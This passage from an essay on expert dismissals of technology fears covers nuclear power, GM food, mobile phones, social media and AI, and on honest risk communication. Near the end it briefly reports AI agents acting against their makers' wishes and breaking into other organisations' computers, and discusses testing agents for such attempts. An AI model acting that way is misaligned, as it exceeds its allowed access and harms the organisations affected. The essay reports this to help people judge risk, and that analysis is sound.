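Narayanan and Kapoor set out the most developed case against the alarm in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can control and that it will change society over decades. They don't mean it is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

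Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing new methods from developing useful products and spreading those products through the economy. The later stages are slow. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings, machinery and jobs around them. Hospitals, banks and courts are slower still, because mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators watch them closely. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power. People decide what an AI system may access, and they can limit it, audit it and switch it off, as they do with other dangerous machines. The two therefore want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and warn that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power.

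The economic evidence mostly supports the early assurances about AI. Todd found that workers used AI for only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, although this was more than the 4% forecasters had expected. Large effects on output have not appeared. Many AI researchers also share the outlook behind the assurances. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam concluded from University College London's 2024 survey that researchers tended to see today's AI as normal technology.

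The normal technology argument is weaker when applied to AI companies. An AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day it is ready, with no customers to persuade or factories to rebuild. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it said anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. The argument allows for faster invention but assumes that people will have time to adapt between advances.

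Partly because of METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

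Research also takes judgement about which problems are worth working on, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised, according to Newsroom America. If AI's judgement improves as slowly as he expects, the speed-up will level off because people will still have to choose the questions. If it improves as fast as AI's coding has, the main constraint in the normal technology argument won't apply where it matters most. It is still unclear whether AI will turn out to be a normal technology, but the forecast by Lifland and colleagues can be checked by the end of 2027.

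## What separated the sound dismissals from the mistaken ones?

The sound dismissals usually came from experts who had looked for the harm in a way that could have found it, and who claimed no more than their search supported. Experts who were mistaken had often treated a short or narrow record as proof of safety. How much checking a dismissal needs also depends on how often warnings turn out to be false, because if nearly all of them did, experts could dismiss every fear and seldom be wrong.

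### How often do warnings prove false?

In 2001 the European Environment Agency, an EU body, published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of cases in which officials had ignored signs of danger, including asbestos, mad cow disease and the collapse of the Californian sardine fishery. The editors also asked industry representatives for cases in which precautions had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. Maynard, in a journal review with the same title, thought the book was meant to encourage regulators to apply the precautionary principle, which means acting against a serious danger before the proof is complete. Because the book collects ignored warnings that came true, it cannot show how many other warnings proved unfounded.

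In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume (2013), Hansen and Tickner looked for the opposite mistake. They gathered 88 cases that other writers had described as over-regulation, mostly from four books. Only four met their definition of a false alarm, which required that regulators had acted against a suspected danger and that later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the danger did not exist.

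| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

In the swine flu case, the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came. About 40 million people had the injection before officials stopped the programme because it seemed to cause a rare nerve disease in roughly one person in 100,000 to 200,000. The other three cases were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to approve irradiated food, and the extra maize farmers planted in 1971 in case a crop disease returned in force.

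Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. They set out to judge regulation, so their numbers don't support that conclusion for public fears. Many parents wrongly feared that the MMR vaccine caused autism, but the table doesn't count this as a false alarm because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Among cases with a definite answer, the table has 4 false alarms and 28 real risks. If all 11 unregulated alarms were also false, 15 of 43 alarms would be false, or about a third.

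Critics also object to how the two researchers sorted the cases. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, responded to an earlier version of the review and argued that its criteria could label even a nonexistent risk as "real". For example, regulators often assume the worst when they set a limit, and he complained that the review treated these assumptions as true values. In an article for Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, a British advocacy group, called the "high confidence" test subjective and the decision to leave the verdict on GM crops open a knee-jerk reaction. It also wrongly accused the review of leaving the MMR question open.

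Cox's objection is the stronger one. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently. They did not decide whether a 1959 scare about weedkiller on American cranberries was a false alarm, but the sociologist Allan Mazur counted it as one. They also wrote that the 1975 reactor study ignored human error, although Norman Rasmussen's team had included it.

Collections of old newspaper scares have the opposite bias. Someone who gathers past warnings about novels, radio serials or comic books will pick the ones that look silly now. A scare that came true, such as the one about thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, is remembered as a discovery, so these collections rarely include it. They would therefore be lists of false alarms even if hardly any warnings were false. The books that supplied most of Hansen and Tickner's cases lean the same way, since many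 of their authors wanted to show that regulators overreact.

A list of warnings is fairer if its compiler did not yet know how the cases would end. Edward Lawless came close to this in a 1977 book on public controversies over technology. About thirty years later, Mazur returned to 31 of Lawless's cases, dating from 1948 to 1971. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to a review of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms* in the magazine *Resources*. With so few cases, the true share of valid warnings could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%, and Lawless's list covers only warnings that became public controversies. But the results are enough to show that nobody can safely dismiss a warning just because it is a warning.

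Mazur also looked for early signs that separated the two groups. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were more often true than those from an official or a campaign group. Heavy news coverage made no difference. These signs are only a rough guide, since Rachel Carson was writing as a journalist and citizen when she warned about the pesticide DDT, and campaigners found StarLink maize in taco shells.

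### Mobile phones and brain cancer

Experts' dismissal of the fear that mobile phones cause brain cancer has held up. By the early 2010s several expert panels had concluded that phones probably did no harm over less than ten years of use, but that there was too little data on longer use. Hansen and Tickner therefore left the question open. In 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic", mainly because two large studies had linked phones to tumours in the head.

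The World Health Organization later commissioned a review of the studies of people, *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, 2024), which combined results from 63 articles covering 22 countries. Phone users were 1.01 times as likely as others to develop glioma, a type of brain cancer, with a margin of error from 0.89 to 1.13. Glioma affects about six in 100,000 adults a year, so even at the top of that range phones would add fewer than one case per 100,000 a year. The risk did not rise with hours of calls or with years since first using a phone, even after ten years or more.

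The review also helps explain the earlier alarm. Researchers had asked people who already had tumours how they used to hold their phones. In some studies, patients seemed to have more tumours on the side where they held the phone and fewer on the other side, with no increase overall. Phones are unlikely to protect the other side of the head, so patients had probably misremembered which side they had used. Cancer registries also don't show the rise in national rates that would have occurred if ten years of phone use raised the risk of glioma by more than half. *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields* (Pappas, 2026) also cites a 2024 study that followed more than 250,000 people and found no increase.

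The main evidence on the other side comes from rats. Mevissen and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*, reviewed 52 animal studies, also with World Health Organization funding. They found high-certainty evidence that radio waves cause gliomas and a rare heart tumour in male rats. Australia's radiation safety agency, ARPANSA, describes the response in its *Commentary on the systematic review of radiofrequency field exposure and animal cancer* (2026). German government scientists objected that Mevissen's team had planned to pool the studies statistically but had not done so. When the German scientists pooled them, the odds of glioma were 3.3 times as high in exposed rats, but the uncertainty range was 0.46 to almost 24, so they rated the evidence as weak. The range for the heart tumour, 1.5 to 55, still pointed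 to some increase.

Researchers in Japan and Korea then repeated the most alarming experiment. Imaida and colleagues (2026), in *The International Collaborative Animal Study of mobile phone radiofrequency radiation carcinogenicity*, exposed male rats to radiation at fifty times the whole-body limit for the public, for more than 18 hours a day over two years. They found no significant rise in tumours, and neither did the Korean team. Three critics quoted in Microwave News' *Commentary on Japanese-Korean NTP Lite Project* (2026) replied that the studies tested only one level of exposure and had too little statistical power. The criticism is fair, because a small experiment can easily miss a rare tumour, but the studies of people are much larger and concern the phones people actually use.

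The evidence does not support the fear for adults. It is weaker for children and young people, where the range, from 0.74 to 1.51, does not rule out a moderate increase. In September 2026 the American health department, HHS (2026), asked experts and the public for evidence on wireless radiation. According to Pappas, it also invited stories from people who believe devices have harmed them. Such stories can suggest what to study, but they can't show whether phone users get more tumours than other people.

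### Did anyone look hard enough?

"No evidence of harm" can mean that researchers searched thoroughly and found nothing, or that nobody searched. Statisticians use the rule of three to judge how much a clean record proves. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

The rule gives the highest rate *p* at which a clean record would still have at least a 5% chance. The chance of seeing no events in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

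By 1975, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. From that record, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the core melt rate of 3/200, or one in 67 per reactor-year. Rasmussen's estimate of one in 20,000 was 300 times lower. Supporting it from operating experience alone would have taken 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt, three times as long as all the world's power reactors have run to date.

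The same calculation applies to tests of AI. Suppose a company gives an AI agent 1,000 test tasks, and it never tries to break into another computer. The true rate of attempts could still be as high as three in 1,000. If customers then gave the agent a million tasks a day, it could attempt up to 3,000 break-ins daily. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the company would need three million tests without an attempt.

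Even those figures are optimistic. The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use, and a thousand variations on one easy task provide much less evidence than a thousand realistic trials. It also assumes that testers notice every failure, but in 2026 AI companies took months to report some of their agents' actions. If testers notice only half of the failures, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*.

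By the same rule, the International Chernobyl Project could conclude little about thyroid cancer from examining about 1,350 people. Even if all of them had been exposed children and none had cancer, the rate could still have been one in 450, roughly eighty times the actual rate among Belarusian children in 1991. By contrast, the evidence on GM food covered whole countries and billions of farm animals.

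### Are the error bands wide enough?

In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who co-wrote *Rating the Risks*, tested the error ranges that physicists had published with their measurements of physical constants. They compared old measurements with later, more precise values and found that physicists had regularly understated their errors. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge put the speed of light at 299,776 kilometres per second, plus or minus 4. The modern value is 16 kilometres per second higher, a difference of four times his stated error.

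Someone estimating the risk of a rare accident usually can't repeat the experiment with better equipment, as physicists measuring a constant can, so there is more reason to expect the estimated range to be too narrow. Harold Lewis's group found this problem in Rasmussen's study. The 2016 assurances that human-level AI was at least decades away had the same weakness.

A small chance that a risk analysis is wrong can matter more than the risk it calculates. Suppose analysts calculate that a reactor has a one in 20,000 chance of melting down each year. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance they have missed something that makes the true figure one in 200. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 1/20,000 + 0.1 × 1/200, or about one in 1,800. That is about eleven times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the analysts are wrong. An expert who gives only the calculated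 figure can therefore mislead people even when the calculation is probably right.

Giving a wide range of estimates is less reassuring, but often more honest. The National Cancer Institute's highest estimate of the thyroid cancers caused by fallout from the Nevada nuclear tests, for example, was almost twenty times its lowest.

### Who produced the data, and who profits?

The Atomic Energy Commission, Monsanto and Meta all had a stake in reassuring the public, and all withheld facts that would have weakened the reassurance.

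Opinion polls can have the same problem. The National Academies' *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (2023), a report chapter on American attitudes to nuclear power, notes that only polls commissioned by the industry showed consistent support. They found more supporters than opponents every time but once, around the time of Chernobyl, while support in independent polls rose and fell.

Hansen and Tickner cite evidence that some companies recruit respected scientists in advance to cast doubt on any danger that might involve their products. They also cite the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, who argues that people with a stake in a technology often assess its risks and tend to underestimate them even without lying, partly because they count dangers they have not identified as zero.

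A financial interest does not make a claim false. Companies supplied much of the evidence that GM food is safe to eat, and their conclusion has held up. Critics and public bodies are not always neutral either. ARPANSA (2024), for example, announced the phone review with a statement by Ken Karipidis, who led the review and works for the agency. It is therefore more useful to ask whether an unfavourable result would have reached the public, and whether someone without a stake has repeated the work. The phone review passes both tests reasonably well, because it combined published studies by many separate teams and its methods were open to criticism.

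### How close is the speaker to the work?

People who produce technical knowledge are often less sure of it than the people who use it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the engineers behind nuclear missile guidance, called this pattern the certainty trough. On a graph of uncertainty against people's distance from the work, the curve dips in the middle. The makers are quite uncertain, because they know which measurements were awkward and which assumptions they had to guess. Managers, buyers and officials one step away are the most confident, because they rely on the result without having seen its weak points. Uncertainty rises again among outsiders who distrust the institution or favour a rival technology.

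The nuclear cases fit this pattern. Engineers argued over the odds of an accident, while a regulator's chairman praised Rasmussen's report and a Soviet minister confidently gave American readers a figure. In the 1960s, IBM's sales staff reduced a complicated question about machines to a slogan.

Lack of expertise does not explain other cases. Arthur Samuel built a program that played draughts and was still certain that machines posed no threat. The four Monsanto scientists who thought weeds were unlikely to become resistant to glyphosate knew the chemistry as well as anyone.

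The evidence about AI is mixed too. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote that their survey of AI researchers supported the idea that "distance lends enchantment", because those closest to the technology were the most uncertain. But they did not measure closeness directly. Company researchers, who more often said that the public worries too much, may know the leading systems better or have more reason to defend them. The survey more clearly supports the far side of the trough, where people distant from the technology are also uncertain. When asked about the use of public text and images to train AI, about 5% of the researchers said they didn't know, compared with 25% of the British public.

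The certainty trough is most useful as a reason to read what a technology's makers wrote for each other. Rasmussen's engineers, for example, put their estimates of cancer deaths in their main report but not in the charts for the public.

### The four technologies compared

The table applies the four checks to the main fears about each technology. "Thin evidence" means the search was too small, short or indirect to support the dismissal. "Narrow range" means experts understated their uncertainty. "Interested source" means much of the reassurance came from people with a stake in it. "Distant speaker" means much of it came from people who relied on the work but had not done it.

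| Technology | What people feared | Verdict | Checks that would have given warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Reactors would melt down | Borne out | Thin evidence, narrow range, interested source, distant speaker |
| | A meltdown would kill thousands at once | Not borne out | Thin evidence, narrow range, interested source |
| | Operators and officials would hide dangers | Partly | Interested source |
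| | Fallout from the Nevada tests would cause cancer | Partly | Thin evidence, interested source |
| | Chernobyl would give children cancer | Borne out | Thin evidence, interested source |
| | Radiation from Fukushima would make many people ill | Not borne out | None |
| GM food | Eating it would make people ill | Not borne out | Interested source |
| | The crops would spread beyond control | Partly | Interested source |
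| | Weeds and insects would adapt | Borne out | Thin evidence, interested source |
| | A few firms would gain power over seed | Borne out | None |
| Social media | It would make young people unhappier on average | Partly | Thin evidence |
| | It caused most of the rise in teenage depression | Open | Thin evidence |
| | It would seriously harm a minority | Borne out for abuse, partly for depression | Thin evidence |
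| | Companies would hide evidence of harm | Borne out for Meta, open for others | Interested source |
| AI | Human-level machines were nearer than experts said | Partly | Narrow range |
| | Machines would act against their makers' wishes | Partly | Thin evidence, interested source, distant speaker |
| | It would cause mass unemployment | Not borne out in the 1960s, open now | Thin evidence |
| | It could wipe out humanity | Open | Thin evidence |

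The checks would also have cast doubt on two dismissals that proved right, of fears that a meltdown would cause mass deaths and that GM food would make people ill. A dismissal that fails a check therefore deserves a closer look, but the fear may still be unjustified. The checks would have missed the growth of the seed companies' power, because safety tests don't measure it.

A handful of chosen cases like these cannot yield a tested rule. Nuclear power, GM food, social media and AI are famous because people argued about them, and anyone who fills in the last column already knows how most of the arguments turned out. Patterns can also appear by chance in so few cases. A check no better than a coin toss would match all four outcomes one time in 16, and at least one of four such checks would do so about 23% of the time.

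A proper test would need a list of dismissals that someone had drawn up before the outcomes were known, as Lawless did with warnings. People who did not know the outcomes would score each dismissal on the four checks, and researchers would then see whether the dismissals with more warnings failed more often. Dozens of cases would be enough to detect a strong link, but a weak one would need hundreds.

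## How can a researcher state a risk without talking down or giving false comfort?

A researcher can give the size of a risk as a number or range where the evidence allows, explain where the figure came from, and admit what nobody knows. Experiments suggest that this reduces trust only slightly. Frank bad news puts some people off, but so does vague reassurance, and reassurance that proves false can damage trust for years.

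### Mad cow disease

In November 1986 British government vets identified BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle that newspapers later called mad cow disease. The government asked a group of scientists under the zoologist Richard Southwood whether BSE threatened people. In February 1989 they judged the risk remote. They thought BSE had come from scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for more than two centuries, apparently without harming anyone who ate them. They also warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong.

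That was a sensible guess, but in May 1990 a pet cat died of a similar disease, which suggested that BSE could pass between species. Within days John Gummer, the agriculture minister, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. The government's chief medical officer said that everyone, including children, could eat beef safely.

The government had already banned the riskiest parts of cattle, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food in November 1989. The ban probably saved lives, but inspectors found in 1995 that many slaughterhouses were not removing these parts properly. People who constantly hear that a danger is remote have little reason to guard against it.

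On 20 March 1996 Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, told Parliament that doctors had found ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease, mostly in young people. The most likely cause was exposure to BSE. The European Union banned exports of British beef a week later. By February 2025 the new form had killed all 178 known patients in the United Kingdom, 123 of them confirmed cases and 55 probable, according to the National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit (2025).

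People who feared that BSE would spread to humans were right, but the epidemic many of them expected has not come. Nobody could have known at the time that it wouldn't. In 2000 Azra Ghani and colleagues calculated in *Nature* that the deaths so far were consistent with anything from 63 to 136,000 cases among people thought to be genetically susceptible. A range that wide is hard to put in a headline, but it accurately described what scientists knew.

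A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips concluded in October 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent an overreaction. For years they cited Southwood's report as if it had settled the question, and they seldom repeated its warning. According to The Independent, the inquiry found that expert committees had repeatedly watered down their assessments "out of anxiety not to cause public alarm". The inquiry also concluded that uncertainty can be a reason to act.

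### Trust is easier to lose than to win

Phillips's team thought the public felt betrayed in 1996 and stopped believing what the government said about risk. Paul Slovic had studied how this happens in a 1993 paper, *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*. He gave 103 students 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear power plant and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in the people who ran it. Bad news, such as a lie by the plant's officials, had far more effect than good news, such as a year without safety problems.

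Slovic thought this was partly because bad news is easier to notice. A lie or an accident happens on a particular day, but good management mostly means that nothing happens.

His experiment probably exaggerates the difference, because a lie is a bigger event than a quiet year, and students may not react to real news as they predict. George Cvetkovich and colleagues found in 2002 that people who already trusted an industry judged the same events more favourably than people who did not. Early mistakes therefore do more harm, because someone who has lost trust will interpret the next announcement less generously.

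### Ranges and vague words

Experts often fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether this happens in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only one figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or were told that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower".

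On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.5 among people who saw the single figure, 4.3 among those who saw the range and 3.5 among those who read the vague sentence. The table shows the pooled results of all four experiments as differences, in standard deviations, from people who saw no mention of uncertainty.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Number seemed more uncertain by | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
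|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | 0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Vague sentence | 0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If we picked at random one person who saw the single figure and one who saw the range, the first would trust the figure more about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the range made no difference. If the second person had read the vague sentence instead, that would rise to about 65%.

Van der Bles and colleagues used migration figures in one experiment because they expected people to react differently on a divisive subject. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but adding a range to the figures affected them no differently from anyone else. In another experiment, with 1,531 readers on the BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate (3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%") had no detectable effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. These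 readers already thought highly of the statisticians, so the result may not apply to an institution that people distrust.

When the text described a figure only as "estimated", readers did not notice any uncertainty. Halving or doubling the width of a range did not change how uncertain readers thought the figure was. People notice a range but may not know whether it is wide, so a writer has to tell them.

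Other research mostly supports this. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a 2023 paper, found that admitting uncertainty without numbers lowered trust in the information more than giving a range did, but had an inconsistent effect on trust in the source. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, reports that in earlier studies of environmental health risks, between 25% and 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as the opposite.

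### What a range buys later

Giving a range should also protect the researcher when the news gets worse. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns tested this in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* with 2,165 British adults in December 2020, as the first COVID-19 vaccines were arriving. Everyone read the same estimate of a hypothetical vaccine's safety or effectiveness, but only some saw the range around it. Those who saw the range were no less willing to have the vaccine than those who saw only the estimate.

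All the participants then received updated figures, which were worse than the estimate but just inside the range. People who had seen the range lost less confidence in the vaccine. They had already heard that the result might be this bad, whereas the others learned that the experts had been too optimistic.

Giving a range protects the speaker only if the range reflects the real uncertainty. A 95% range should exclude the true figure one time in 20, but experts tend to make their ranges too narrow, so this happens more often. When it does, the speaker may look worse than if they had given no range, because the range implied that someone had considered what could go wrong.

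The findings also apply less directly to AI. Reviewing earlier research, Stedtnitz and colleagues note that people react most negatively to uncertainty caused by disagreement among experts, and hardly at all to uncertainty caused by limited data. Much of the uncertainty about AI comes from disagreement among experts. A researcher who admits that colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe far higher or lower than she does may lose some trust, even though leaving out that disagreement would mislead people.

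### When candour has a price

Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested the effects of being frank about bad news in experiments with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans, published in 2021. Some participants read openly negative facts about a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine, such as that it was less safe or effective than a flu vaccine. Others read vague reassurances, such as that its side effects were "acceptable".

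People who read the negative facts were less willing to have the vaccine. But Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* explains that vague reassurance also lowered willingness, and Stedtnitz and colleagues point out that the frank version lowered it barely more. Vague reassurance also reduced trust in the health authorities and encouraged conspiracy theories, while openness protected trust. Petersen argued that doubts based on facts are easier to answer, because officials can still explain why the vaccine is worth having.

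In 2022, John Kerr and colleagues at Cambridge reported a similar trade-off with nuclear power in *PNAS Nexus*. In two British experiments, one on vaccines and one on nuclear power, people read either a persuasive message or a balanced one that gave benefits, harms and uncertainties. People trusted the two vaccine messages equally. They trusted the balanced message about nuclear power more, but those who read the persuasive one supported nuclear power more strongly. In both experiments, people who began neutral or opposed trusted the balanced message more. A speaker who wants immediate support may therefore do better with a one-sided message, even if people trust it less.

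People who doubt the authorities often complain that they were told too little. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said what scientists and politicians had told them made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 91% blamed communication they could not understand, and about 61% felt that important information was missing. Some may have been justifying a view they already held, so the survey can't show that better information would have persuaded them.

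Exaggerating uncertainty is misleading too. In 2025 the CDC, the American public health agency, changed its public information on vaccines and autism. The old version accurately reported that there is no link. The new one gave no new evidence but emphasised that scientists could not rule a link out. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read the old version, the new version or neither. Those who read the new version thought vaccines were riskier and were less willing to be vaccinated.

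The uncertainty a researcher expresses therefore has to match the evidence. A scientist who says that phones "might" cause brain cancer and that a new AI agent "might" break into a computer uses the same word for a danger that large studies have not found and one that has already happened.

### Scientists who admit their limits

Jonah Koetke and colleagues reported five studies with 2,034 people in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. Participants who read about an intellectually humble scientist, meaning one who recognises that he or she may be wrong, trusted the scientist and the research more than participants who read about a scientist who lacked this humility.

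Most of these experiments had somebody else describe the scientist as humble, instead of having the scientist list their own doubts. Readers may admire a humble scientist and still be put off by a paragraph of caveats. *The relationship between trust and humility*, a 2026 systematic review, found that intellectual humility led to trust in some studies but not in others, though most of that research is not about scientists.

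In a 2025 survey of about 72,000 people in 68 countries, led by Viktoria Cologna and published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, most people thought scientists were competent, but only 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views. Scientists can't fix that by admitting the limits of their knowledge unless they also ask their audience questions.

### Letting people choose

Giving people a choice may reassure them more than giving them information. In 2012 the board of the American Association for the Advancement of Science argued that compulsory labels on GM food would mislead and falsely alarm shoppers. Vermont began requiring such labels in July 2016, but a federal law overrode the rule within weeks. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared changes in attitudes in Vermont with those in the rest of the country, and reported in *Science Advances* in 2018 that the labels had reduced opposition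 to GM food by 19%.

This result comes from a single state, and the researchers had to combine different surveys for Vermont and the country as a whole, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. But they found no sign of the alarm the scientists had predicted. The labels gave shoppers control over what they ate, which Slovic's work suggests would make the risk feel smaller. They may also have shown shoppers how many familiar products already contained GM ingredients.

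### Tests of messages about AI

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of which AI messages would get people to act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they surveyed 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set.

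Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall but fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Trippenbach and colleagues think it ranked low because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to dangers that resemble their own experience. They acknowledge that they have not tested these explanations for AI.

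The method shows only which of the 18 messages people prefer, so even the top one might not move people to sign a petition, and even the last one might. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist, while the other two averaged about zero. Even for jobs, the most popular theme, people in the team's focus groups rarely connected the danger to politics and tended to see retraining as their own responsibility.

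Trippenbach and colleagues openly campaign for regulation. They recommend starting with everyday harms, because rules made in response, such as independent audits, could later help prevent catastrophes. They also note that vivid stories can make a harm seem more common than it is, and they consider such stories useful for drawing attention to AI regardless of how common the harm is. Someone trying to inform people would have to correct that impression.

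A researcher who mainly fears human extinction but talks about jobs because that message tests better with the public is hiding her main concern. If people find out, they will have reason to distrust her next warning, and critics who already think AI warnings are marketing will have a stronger case.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms. They measured how worried people were but not whether the worry fitted the evidence, so they cannot show how to inform people well. A study that tested this would show people different messages, then ask them what AI systems have done, who discovered it, how often it happened and what experts disagree about. The best message would leave the fewest people greatly overestimating or underestimating the risk, even if it changed nobody's mind about regulation.

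### Asking people before deciding

Baruch Fischhoff, who co-wrote *Rating the Risks* with Slovic, described in 1995 how experts on risk communication had learned their trade. At first they thought they only had to get the numbers right. Then they thought they had to tell people the numbers, explain them, show that people accepted similar risks elsewhere (as the 1975 reactor summary did) and treat people politely. They thought of making the public their partners only at the end.

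Slovic's 1993 experiment supports that last step. The only good news about the imaginary nuclear plant that strongly raised trust was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had the legal power to shut the plant down.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, came close to this in 1976, when Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory there for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Some scientists worried that the altered bacteria could escape and cause disease. The city council asked for a pause on the riskier experiments, and the city set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Its members were residents, most without scientific training. They included a nurse, a social worker, and the chairman, a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business.

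The members questioned scientists on both sides for about four months. In January 1977 they recommended that the research go ahead under the federal safety guidelines and some extra precautions of their own, and the council made these rules law the next month. The board could have said no to the research. Its members knew almost nothing about genetics when they started, but they produced rules that scientists could work with. Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology.

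But the board's job was to consider only the danger to public health. It didn't decide whether people ought to alter genes at all, or who should profit from it, and those arguments returned with GM crops.

The community panel at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California had much less power and could only advise. Southern California Edison, which ran the plant, closed it for good in 2013 after steam generator tubes wore out early. The next year the company set up the panel of local people to discuss how to dismantle the plant and what to do with about 1,600 tonnes of used fuel. The fuel stayed beside the beach, mainly because the federal government had never opened a permanent place to put it.

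The panel had no power and could not move the fuel, but its meetings gave people a place to speak, which made a dangerous mistake harder to keep quiet. In August 2018 a canister of used fuel weighing about 50 tonnes caught on a ledge while workers were lowering it into storage, and could have fallen more than five metres. The public learned of this six days later, when David Fritch, a safety worker at the site, described it at a panel meeting. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later fined the company $116,000.

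Panels on AI have mostly had even less influence. In early 2024, Belgium invited 60 randomly chosen residents to spend three weekends discussing AI and advising politicians, but European Union negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, in December 2023.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Only about half of the resulting rules overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's rules and found it less biased than a model trained on the company's rules, and about as capable. The company kept its own rules for its products, although it later added a principle about disability that came from the exercise. Participants could influence how a chatbot behaves, but nobody asked them whether companies should build more powerful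 ones.

The Cambridge board had more influence because it met before the laboratory opened and the council could turn its advice into law. An AI company that wanted to give people the same influence would have to ask them before training or releasing a model, and agree beforehand what it would do if they said no.

### Two statements about AI, rewritten

The usual ways of talking about AI leave out most of what a listener would need to judge it. A dismissive researcher might say: "AI is only software. It does what people tell it, and fears of losing control come from films." A more honest version, as of December 2026, might be:

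> AI agents usually do what people ask, and when they haven't, the reported damage has been small. But they sometimes act against their makers' wishes. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, and agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into other organisations' computers. Most of this evidence comes from the companies, so I can't say how many cases they missed or how often agents misbehave. I don't know whether more capable agents will misbehave more or less. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, and outside testers now study some of the companies' models. I think the danger of losing control is low today, because the agents in these cases seem to have been trying to finish jobs that people gave them. I would change my mind if an agent pursued a goal of its own across unrelated tasks, or if agents kept getting past new restrictions as quickly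 as engineers added them.

The researcher still thinks the danger is low. But listeners can see why, and they know what news should worry them. They can also disagree about whether a low risk is acceptable without disputing the facts.

An alarmed researcher might say: "AI will kill us all by the end of the decade." Rewritten, this might become:

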